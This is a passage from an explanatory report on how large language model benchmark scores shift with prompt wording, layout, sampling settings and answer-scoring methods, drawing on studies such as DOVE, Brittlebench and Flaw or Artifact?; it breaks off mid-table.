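# How far results from large language models depend on the prompt, and how such results should be reported

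## What is a prompt-dependent result?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue a piece of text, called the prompt. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: instructions, any examples, and the question. To find out what a model can do, researchers give it a set of questions and publish the share it answers correctly as a score, such as 78% on a medical exam. People use these scores to rank models and to decide whether a model is fit for a job. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that people also use them to judge whether a technology needs regulation.

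A model may answer the same question differently if its wording or layout changes. A result is prompt-dependent to the extent that it changes with the prompt. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues found that an OpenAI model ranked first of four under one instruction and last under another with the same meaning. A score therefore describes a model together with the prompt, settings and marking rule that produced it.

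### From exam question to published score

MedQA is a widely used set of medical exam questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected it from licensing exams and practice tests. The English part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. For each English question, they shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving one right answer and three wrong ones.

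One question, or item, describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days and recently had unprotected sex while travelling. His urine contains no blood but tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from white blood cells, and microscopy shows a moderate number of those cells. A urine culture is negative. The options for the most likely cause are (A) *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, (B) systemic lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease, (C) *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and (D) *Treponema pallidum*, which causes syphilis. The correct answer is A.

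Before a model can answer, a program has to turn this entry in a data file into a prompt. It uses a prompt template, which is a fixed wording and layout with gaps for each item's details. The MedQA template in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) puts the case after "Question:", lists the options after "Choices:" with their letters in brackets, and ends with "Answer:". The exam does not require that layout. For *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of 30 medical tests, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues used each test's original prompt where one existed, otherwise a prompt already in common use, and wrote their own only when they found neither.

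A system prompt, few-shot examples, or both may also come before the item. A system prompt holds standing instructions, which in everyday products usually come from the developer, not the user. Where the existing prompt did not specify an answer format, Warner and colleagues added a short system prompt that told the model to think step by step and explained how to present its answer. Few-shot examples are solved questions of the same type that the researcher inserts. A prompt without any is called zero-shot.

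The model's reply may be the single letter A or several paragraphs that end in a diagnosis, and another program has to find the answer in it. This step is called answer extraction. Warner and colleagues built a program that looks first for a bare letter, then for a letter in front of the option's text, then for a letter near a phrase such as "the answer is", then for a letter towards the end with no negation beside it ("not C"), and finally for the text of the option itself in the first or last sentence. Such rules make mistakes. This program marks a reply wrong if the right answer appears only in the middle of a paragraph.

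Some researchers compare the probabilities of the answer options instead of having the model write a reply. For each option aᵢ, they compute the probability that the model would continue the prompt x with exactly that text, and they count the option with the highest log P(aᵢ | x) as the model's answer. The log-probability of a text is the sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer options tend to score lower, and researchers often divide by length to correct for this. Biderman and colleagues note that many companies that offer their models only over the internet do not disclose the probabilities this method requires.

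Either way, the item earns 1 mark or 0. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of items, so on the 1,273 test items each right answer adds about 0.08 percentage points, and random guessing would score about 25%. The best system Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 reached 36.7%, and the models of Warner and colleagues averaged 78.4%. Accuracy can also be averaged in more than one way. On MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, Biderman and colleagues report that averaging over all questions gives a result several points different from averaging the subject scores.

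### Why an identical prompt can give different answers

A model produces its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a number z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these logits into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and starts again with the longer text.

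Temperature, written T, is a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. It appears in the formula for the probability of token i:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose that at T = 1 a model answering the case above gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. At T = 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.93. At T = 2, it falls to 0.47, and the probability of D rises to 0.13.

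With these invented numbers, two runs of the identical prompt at T = 1 produce different letters with probability 1 − (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.475. A model that writes out its reasoning first may sample hundreds of tokens before it reaches a letter, and an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

A model's reply to the same prompt often varies even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. The main reason, according to a Thinking Machines Lab article quoted by Willison (2025), is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the server's load. Batch size can affect the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round as they add, a different order can very slightly change the sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one is picked.

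Many users can no longer set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the company's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards reject any request with a non-default temperature, and even on earlier models a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list the same restriction for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, generally accept no sampling settings either, according to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's forum. Researchers who can set the temperature may still not hold it constant across models. Warner and colleagues used the temperature each developer recommended, which was 1.0 for GPT-5.1 and 0 for MedGemma 27B.

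Repeatability is agreement between repeated runs with everything held the same. Reproducibility is agreement when other people repeat the work, or when a stated condition such as the prompt changes. Nobody can interpret a failure of reproducibility without some idea of repeatability, because the results from two prompts may differ no more than the results from running one prompt twice.

### Rewording, prompt engineering and new information

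Suppose a model answers A to the case of the 27-year-old under one prompt and C under another. What we can conclude from the different answers depends on what changed between the prompts.

Some changes to a prompt alter only its form. The question might say "what best explains his symptoms" instead of "the most likely cause for the patient's symptoms", the template might print "A." instead of "(A)", or the prompt might contain a typing error. The chlamydia option, which is the correct answer, might also move to third place and become C, in which case the marking program has to count C as correct. These changes are meaning-preserving because the patient, the findings and the correct diagnosis stay the same. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) calls two such prompts intent-aligned. A doctor would have no reason to answer them differently. If the model's diagnosis shifts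 more than it does when the same prompt is rerun, the shift is called instability, and the amount of instability is the model's prompt sensitivity.

Researchers can easily compare the effect of changing a prompt with the variation between plain reruns. Warner and colleagues ran a 100-question test repeatedly, first shuffling the answer options between runs and then keeping their order fixed. The gap between Grok 4's best and worst scores fell from 11 points to 2, so most of the variation came from the order of the options and not from sampling.

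Checking that a rewording preserves the meaning takes more care. In the case, the patient "denies" pelvic pain. Writing that he has no pelvic pain turns his statement into a fact, which could matter in another case. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model paraphrase instructions, checked the paraphrases by hand, and rejected 10% of them for one group of tasks and about 16% for another. Anyone who skips this check will count some sensible changes of answer as instability. Stability also doesn't prove quality, since a model that picks lupus under every wording is stable even if lupus is wrong.

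In prompt engineering, by contrast, the researcher changes the prompt on purpose to get better answers. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it names a letter. This instruction adds no information about the patient. When it helps, it does so because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, and the final letter now follows a passage about white cells and a negative culture instead of coming directly after "Answer:". If the model moves from C to A, the earlier prompt had failed to bring out something the model could do. The effort to bring out such abilities is called elicitation. A gain of this kind is evidence about elicitation, and it would be odd to call it instability.

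With current models, part of the work of eliciting a model's abilities has moved from the prompt into the settings. Claude Opus 5, for example, reasons before replying by default and lets the user choose among five effort levels. Two groups could therefore send the same text to the same model and still elicit different levels of performance if their settings differ.

The remaining possibility is that the new prompt changed the facts. If a line added to the case says that a special urine culture has grown *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the right answer changes from A to C. White cells in the urine with a negative ordinary culture fit urinary tract tuberculosis as well as they fit chlamydia, and the new result confirms tuberculosis. A model should then switch to C, as a good doctor would, and it is worrying if it stays with A. Graders also need to update the answer key, or they will mark the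 correct answer wrong.

Leaving a fact out is harder to judge. Without the leukocyte esterase result and the white cells, the case loses two of the findings that Jin and colleagues single out as key to the answer, yet chlamydia probably remains the best of the four options. Ideally the model would become less certain, but an answer given as a single letter cannot show that. Some questions may be unanswerable without the missing fact. A physician who reviewed MedQA items for Warner and colleagues judged that nobody could answer one about a man with chest pain, because it refers to an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, that the data do not include. It is reasonable for a model's choice to vary on such an item.

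Real prompts often mix these changes. A few-shot example is meant to show the model the format, but if the solved case is about another young man with chlamydia, it also supplies medical information. A "better prompt" that includes a page from a treatment guideline adds such information explicitly. In both cases the score rises partly because the new prompt contains information that the original lacked, so it is a mistake to attribute the whole rise to phrasing.

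### Measuring the movement

The table below gives invented accuracies for three models on the same 1,000 items, under two prompts that differ only in wording.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 74% | 77% | 6 points | 4.2 points |
| Model Y | 78% | 77% | 77.5% | 1 point | 0.7 points |
| Model Z | 75% | 79% | 77% | 4 points | 2.8 points |

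A researcher who used only the first prompt would report that X is the best model and Z the worst. With only the second prompt, they would report the reverse. Model Y has the highest mean score, although it doesn't come first with either prompt.

The range is the highest score minus the lowest. It is easy to understand, but it depends on how many prompts the researcher tried, because an extra prompt can widen it but never narrow it. The standard deviation uses every score. One squares each score's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by the number of scores minus one, and takes the square root. For X the distances are 3 and −3, which gives √18, or 4.2 points. Many papers call one or the other of these figures the "spread", so readers have to check which is meant. They also have to check what varied, because the same ± sign can refer to any of the three kinds of variation that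 Biderman and colleagues distinguish: variation between repeated runs of a model, variation to expect if the test had drawn other questions of the same kind, and variation across prompts.

Rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. Spearman's version is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. X goes from first to third, Y stays second and Z goes from third to first, so the squared differences are 4, 0 and 4, and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1, a complete reversal. Identical orders would give 1. With only three models, this value is weak evidence, since chance alone would reverse the order one time in six. For larger sets of prompts, Mizrahi and colleagues use a related measure, Kendall's W, which is 1 when every prompt puts the models in the same order and approaches 0 as the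 orders agree less.

All of these measures start from accuracy, which can stay the same even when the answers change. Suppose a model gets 770 of the 1,000 items right under both prompts. These may be the same 770 items, or only 540 may be right both times, with the other 460 right under one prompt and wrong under the other. Chatterjee and colleagues add that accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer under every wording from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Their index measures how much the probability of a given reply changes when one prompt replaces another with the same meaning, so it needs no answer key.

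## How far do scores move when only the wording changes?

In the invented table above, a new wording moved one model's score by six points. Published figures range from less than half a point to 98 points. The figure depends on the model, what the researchers changed, and whether they report a typical change or the worst one they found.

### Early results from layout

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the layout of its prompts and kept the words the same. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, a program changed the capitalization of labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", the punctuation and spacing around them, and the numbering of the options. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model Meta released in 2023, differed by 76 points between two layouts.

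That was the extreme case; the median gap between the best and worst of ten random layouts was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model of the same generation, the median gap was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The gaps persisted in larger models, in models with extra training to follow instructions, and in prompts with more few-shot examples.

Gaps of this size can reverse a comparison between models. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would put the other model ahead by at least two points. In 76% of those reversals both results were statistically significant, so a significance test on a single layout would not have shown that the ranking depended on the layout.

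*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that accuracy across valid phrasings of the same problems spans 74.7 points on average, over eight models and three tests. That is the gap between the best and worst results, so it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary rewording changes a score. The paper also reports that rephrasing made correct answers wrong more often than it made wrong answers correct. Some of that asymmetry may be arithmetic, since a model that gets 80% of questions right has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct.

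### Thousands of prompts for one question

Most studies change one feature of the prompt at a time, but *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five together. It used 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice test sets and varied 13 phrasings of the instruction, 6 styles of option label (capital letters, Roman numerals, Greek letters and so on), 7 separators between options, 6 orders of the options, and either zero or five few-shot examples. Together, these variations make 6,552 prompts per question. The models were small open ones from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

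In the most striking result, OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a short text, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Wording alone probably did not cause this range, because the order of the answer options also varied. One possible order always puts the correct option first, and another always puts it last. A model that tends to choose the first option would score close to 100% under one and close to 0% under the other, regardless of how well it could answer the questions. These orders don't change the meaning of any question, but they give the answer key a pattern that no real exam would have.

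Habba and colleagues isolated the effect of one prompt feature by averaging scores over all the others. Measured this way, instruction phrasing alone changed Mistral's average score by 8 points. Adding five solved examples to the prompt narrowed the range of scores, but the range still exceeded 20 points in every test set they chose to illustrate the effect. The prompt made no difference on some questions, which a model got either right under every version or wrong under every version.

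### Synonyms and sentence structure

The wording of the questions can change, as well as the template around them. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite every item of three tests in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive. They ran 23 models on the originals and both rewrites. The newest models were from 2025, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

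The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects; SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a Wikipedia passage; and AMEGA, a set of open questions about 20 clinical cases. An LLM judge marks the AMEGA answers out of 50 against medical guidelines. The SQuAD figures below are F1 scores, which give partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the correct one.

| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
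|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, synonyms | 7.72 points | 3.38 points | 1.25 out of 50 |
| Average drop, rearranged sentences | 1.64 points | 2.72 points | 0.54 out of 50 |
| Agreement of rankings (τ), synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Agreement of rankings (τ), rearranged sentences | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-5-mini's score on MMLU from 80.0% to 70.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 84.9% to 76.1%. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language.

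Their own example gives reason to doubt that the synonyms changed only the wording. The question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The rewrite changed the right option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong one from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of psychological theories, and the question partly tests knowledge of them. The rewriting model was told to preserve technical terms but did not always do so, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check of its work. The 7.72 points therefore reflect both instability and lost information. The 1.64 points for rearranged sentences are a cleaner estimate of how harmless rewording affects MMLU scores.

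Kostić and colleagues also call leaderboards brittle, but the rankings in their table changed less than that word suggests. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped, so it equals 1 when no pair swapped. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that only two or three pairs swapped on MMLU, even though nearly every model lost points. A τ of 0.87 corresponds to about 16 pairs. On SQuAD, rearranging sentences moved GPT-OSS-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 14th to 9th. Several models in that part of the table were within a point of each other on one of the SQuAD measures, so a small shift is enough to move a model several places.

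Larger models lost more points on MMLU (the correlation between size and drop was 0.84), which Kostić and colleagues read as evidence that size does not make models more robust. A floor effect explains some of this, since Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7%, about what guessing gives, and its score had little room to fall. GPT-OSS-120b lost 16% of its margin above guessing (9.7 of 61.1 points), and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B lost 18% (5.7 of 32.2). On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

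### Brittlebench

The broadest of these studies is by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a team mostly at Meta. They used eight tests. Six are multiple-choice, among them MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other two are HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The paper dates from October 2026, but its two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are from 2025, and the open Llama and Qwen models are no newer. They changed the prompts in four ways:

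- Word-level damage covers typing errors, missing small words such as "of", words split or run together, and extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the text.
- Additions give the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or both freely.

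The additions don't fit well with the rest. People give a model a persona to improve its answers, so adding one is closer to prompt engineering than to harmless rewording.

This study checks more thoroughly than the others whether its changes preserve meaning. A change passes if the right answer stays the same and the question keeps everything needed to reach it. For the riskiest kinds of word-level damage, an LLM judge examined 2,400 items and found five failures. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched the judge's 94% of the time. Three annotators also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

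The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests. The prompts included no few-shot examples.

| Model | Word-level damage | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
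| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Damaged words changed Opus 4.5's average score by 6.49 points, compared with 0.38 for paraphrases. The 6.49-point change came from runs of extra spaces, while typing errors alone lowered the score by 4.28 points. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six tests to see how much the averages depend on them, the plausible range was 4.2 to 10.1 points for word-level damage and 0 to 1.5 for paraphrases, so no single test explains the contrast.

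The text was heavily damaged, however. By default the program gave each word a 50% chance of a typing error, and the extra-space version inserted up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. Hardly anyone types like that, so the drops are better evidence about badly garbled text than about ordinary carelessness. Milder settings can still lower scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied typing errors to 100 GSM8K problems at a severity of 0.1, and the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 90% to 70% even with chain-of-thought prompting.

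GPT-5 was an outlier on paraphrases, losing 5.66 points when most of the other models lost less than one. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning because of computing costs, and it scored 74.0% on the unaltered tests, below the 75.7% of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how GPT-5 performs when it reasons at length.

The paper's headline figure of about 21% is the largest drop in the table, measured in percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B lost half its score, falling from 43.5% to 21.9%, when five quotation marks stood at each end of the text. A result that low on mostly four-option questions suggests that some replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, and *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that whether the program can read the answers accounts for much of the difference between layouts. The same quotation marks lowered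 Opus 4.5's score by less than two points, and padding with spaces raised it by 1.5 points.

A very small model's result can depend entirely on how the prompt is worded. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested some of these models on routine decisions inside larger automated systems. On one task, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.913 under one wording and 0.551 under a neutral rewording. Qwen3-0.6B referred nearly every case to someone else under one wording and approved every case under another, which raised its rate of wrong approvals from 0.012 to 1.000. Its ability to tell good cases from bad stayed near chance throughout, so the rewording changed only its default answer.

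Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B appear in both of the large rewording studies. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, synonyms lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 9.3 points and the smaller model's by 8.1. In Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, synonyms lowered the larger model's average score over six tests by only 0.83 points and raised the smaller model's by 2.7. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kostić and colleagues also replaced words in the answer options, as in the Maslow item, while Romanou and colleagues describe paraphrasing the questions. They suggest that their effects were small because a language model's paraphrase standardises the language, which may make it easier to process than the original. That cannot explain the gap between the studies, since a language model wrote the synonyms in both.

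#### Rankings

Romanou and colleagues ranked their six open models on each test before and after each change, and the order differed in 63% of cases. This figure excludes Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Two orders count as different even if only one pair of adjacent models swaps places, which with six models lowers Spearman's ρ only to 0.94. Some adjacent models had similar scores before any change. For example, the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters started 1.7 points apart.

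The correlations are more informative than the 63%. Without few-shot examples, the average correlation ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for added line breaks. The line breaks changed the ranking considerably, since ρ would be 0.66 if the top model of six fell to fourth place and the others kept their order. With few-shot examples, the lowest average was 0.74.

#### Written reasoning and open-ended tasks

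Chain-of-thought prompting did little to make Opus 4.5 less sensitive to errors in the prompt. Typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces together lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without written reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.4 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%). Both drops are smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points that Opus 4.5 lost in the main results under the same changes, possibly because this comparison left out every question for which the program found no answer.

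On HumanEval, word-level damage lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damage into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs would not run. It is doubtful whether such a change preserves meaning, because a split name is an error in code even though a reader can still understand a split word in a sentence. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%, while additions raised the Llama model's score by 11.8 points.

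### How much of the variation is due to the prompt?

Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as the earlier example of 770 right answers showed. Romanou and colleagues therefore look at the answers item by item. Some items are so easy or hard for a model that its result is the same under every prompt, while it gets others right only under some prompts. Their method divides the total variance into a part due to the items and a part due to the prompts.

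Let pᵢ be the share of prompts under which the model gets item i right, and p the average of these shares over all items. An answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so the total variance of the answers is p(1 − p). It splits exactly in two:

p(1 − p) = mean of (pᵢ − p)² + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The item part is the mean of (pᵢ − p)², which is large when some items are reliably right and others reliably wrong. The prompt part is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). An item adds nothing to this part if the answer never changes, and adds the most when the model is right half the time.

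Suppose a model gets the first of three items right under all prompts, the second under none and the third under half of them, so p is 0.5.

| Item | pᵢ | (pᵢ − p)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under all prompts | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right under no prompt | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right under half the prompts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The item part is 0.167 and the prompt part is 0.083, so one third of the variance is due to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. They calculate a model's overall score by dividing the sum of its prompt parts across all tests by the sum of its total variances.

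The prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It accounted for over half on MMLU and GPQA, but the test items accounted for more than the prompt did on the other four multiple-choice tests.

The brittleness score is the prompt's share of the total variance. When a model gets nearly every item right, that total is small, so the prompt can account for half of it and still barely change accuracy. For example, a model might get 98 of 100 items right under every prompt and each of the other two right under half of the prompts. The total variance is then 0.0099 and the prompt part is 0.005, so the brittleness score is 51%, but accuracy always stays between 98% and 100%.

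Brittlebench also has only one run per prompt. Suppose the model guesses on the third item in the example and is right about half the time, even when the prompt stays the same. With a single run for each wording, the calculation would still place the whole 0.083 in the prompt part. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the prompt part as an upper bound. Running Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 reduced this problem but did not remove it. They also point out that the method misses a switch from one wrong answer to another. Harsher changes would raise every brittleness score, they add, so scores can be compared only between models that faced the same changes.

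### Tests of behaviour

All the tests so far have an answer key, but others measure how a model tends to behave. Alignment evaluations, for example, measure whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, including whether it is honest or flatters the user. The result is usually a rate, such as the percentage of replies that contain a lie. If rewording the prompt shifts this rate, the change is harder to interpret than a drop in accuracy on a test with an answer key, because a small change of tone can be a legitimate reason to respond differently.

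Some of the newest models appear in this kind of work. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature that lives on another planet and scores the result for novelty. Its appendix repeats the test with five hand-written rewordings, A to E, and ten responses per model for each of them. These are the average scores of two models from 2026:

| Wording | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Lead of Opus 5.5 |
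|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.26 | 3.20 | 1.06 |
| A | 6.57 | 5.40 | 1.17 |
| B | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0.00 |
| C | 4.50 | 5.07 | −0.57 |
| D | 3.97 | 4.10 | −0.13 |
| E | 3.93 | 4.13 | −0.20 |

Opus 5.5 leads by a point under the original wording. The two models tie under B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leads under C, D and E. Its leads under D and E are small enough to be chance with ten responses each. Both models' scores jump by more than two points under A, which is harder to attribute to chance. The rewordings also aren't all neutral, since C says that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which may steer a model towards particular biological ideas.

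*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found much more stability. The study asked models what they would attend to first and measured how often they put the subject of the question first. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 questions, and 262 of the rewordings passed a check by two other models. Across four models, there was no statistically reliable shift in how often the subject came first. This is reassuring about the averages, but individual answers could have switched in both directions and cancelled out.

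In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) studied agents, models that can take actions such as opening and writing files. They placed ten models in folders of public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals, with instructions as open as "Do what you want." Among other things, they recorded how often an agent wrote a file or set itself a task. To test whether the exact wording mattered, they tried four rewordings on two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

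Rewording the prompt did not change the general character of each model's behaviour, but it did change the rates. Llama-3.1-8B wrote only generic filler under every rewording, and the few files that Qwen2.5-7B wrote agreed with the records. In the city-budget scenario, Llama-3.1-8B produced something in 53% of runs under "Do what you want." and in 80% and 100% of runs under two sentences with the same meaning. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B's output included a statement that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original sentence, in none under one rewording and in all under the other.

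Kozachek and Srivastava then repeated the city-budget scenario with the original sentence and the same 15 seeds (numbers meant to fix the random draws). Llama-3.1-8B produced something in 100% of runs, up from 53% the first time. Sampling alone would seldom produce so large a difference between two sets of 15 runs, so something about the hosted model may have changed in the meantime. Repeating the prompt raised the rate as much as rewording it had. Without the repeat, the whole rise after the rewording would have looked like an effect of the wording.

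## Is the fragility in the model or in the scoring?

If rewording the prompt leads a model to phrase a correct answer in a way the marking program can't read, the score falls even though the model's ability hasn't changed. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies.

### The case against the scoring

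Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six tests, with 12 prompt templates per test. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B), and three were small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, their option labels and the reply format they specify. One specifies the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]", and another ends in "Response:". They scored five of the tests twice, once by a customary rule and once with an LLM judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer. The sixth test, SimpleQA, had no customary rule, so only the judge scored it.

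Their example of a bad rule comes from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts. The correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". The rule counts shared words. Half the words in each answer appear in the other, so the F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The model loses half the mark for spelling out a number. If another template leads it to write "50 years", it gets the full mark, and a researcher who looks only at the scores will see prompt sensitivity.

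The largest contrast was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With the usual method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90.3% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings also became more consistent across templates. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between rankings from different templates.

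| | Customary method, 4 open models | Judge, same 4 models | Judge, all 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The paper's text gives Gemma-2 a range of 17 points under the judge and a standard deviation of 0.5, which can't both be right. Twelve scores with a range of 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least √(2 × 8.5² / 11), or 3.6 points, which occurs when one score lies at each end and the other ten lie exactly halfway. The paper's results for two different judges give standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.48 points, so the standard deviation is the figure to trust. The range may have been 1.7 points, with a zero missing from the text (0.17 instead of 0.017).

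The last column of the table also makes the judge look somewhat better than it is. On ARC-Challenge the three commercial models all averaged above 93% and no open model averaged above 90.3%, so ranking all seven together adds pairs that hardly any template could reverse. The fair comparison is between the first two columns. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the three tests, the judge raised the correlation only to 0.50. Among four models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.8, and moving the top model to third place gives 0.4. The order of the open models on GPQA Diamond therefore still depended a good deal on the template.

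Bad scoring can also be fixed without a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual rule simplifies two expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equal. The rank correlation was 0.96 with both that rule and the judge.

### Two ways of getting an answer

The "fifty years" example illustrates a marking error, but it can't explain the ARC-Challenge result. For the multiple-choice tests, the customary method compared the probabilities of the answer options, so there was no written reply to misread, whereas the judge read a written reply. So when the figure dropped from 28 points to 0.5, the way of getting an answer from the model had changed as well as the way of marking it.

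The templates may explain why the probabilities went wrong. Requesting the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]" makes "I" the most likely next word. The letters A to D all become very improbable as the next word, so the order of their probabilities may have little to do with the option the model would go on to name.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that comparing probabilities is not unreliable in general. The researchers tested eight open models on 52 tasks with varied layouts, and all eight were steadier when scored by comparing option probabilities than by matching written answers exactly against the key. For Gemma-2-9B, the same model as before, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points with probabilities and 16 points with exact matching.

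The two findings are compatible. Seleznyov and colleagues put two solved examples in each prompt, laid out like the question, which show the model that an option comes straight after "Answer:". The multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues contain no examples. In both studies, Gemma-2 looked erratic when the scoring method didn't suit the form of reply the prompt invited, and steady when it did. This supports the main claim of *Flaw or Artifact?*, though the scoring problem here differs from the misread synonyms in its introduction.

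### Which findings are open to the objection?

Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reports results for the same models and templates under two scoring methods. One, Rouge-L, gives partial credit for words that appear in the same order in the reply and the correct answer, so it has the "Fifty years" problem. The other compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. The table shows the gap in score between the best and worst templates, averaged over 11 test sets, for models that Sadrieh trained on a mixture of templates from other tasks.

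| | Rouge-L | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|
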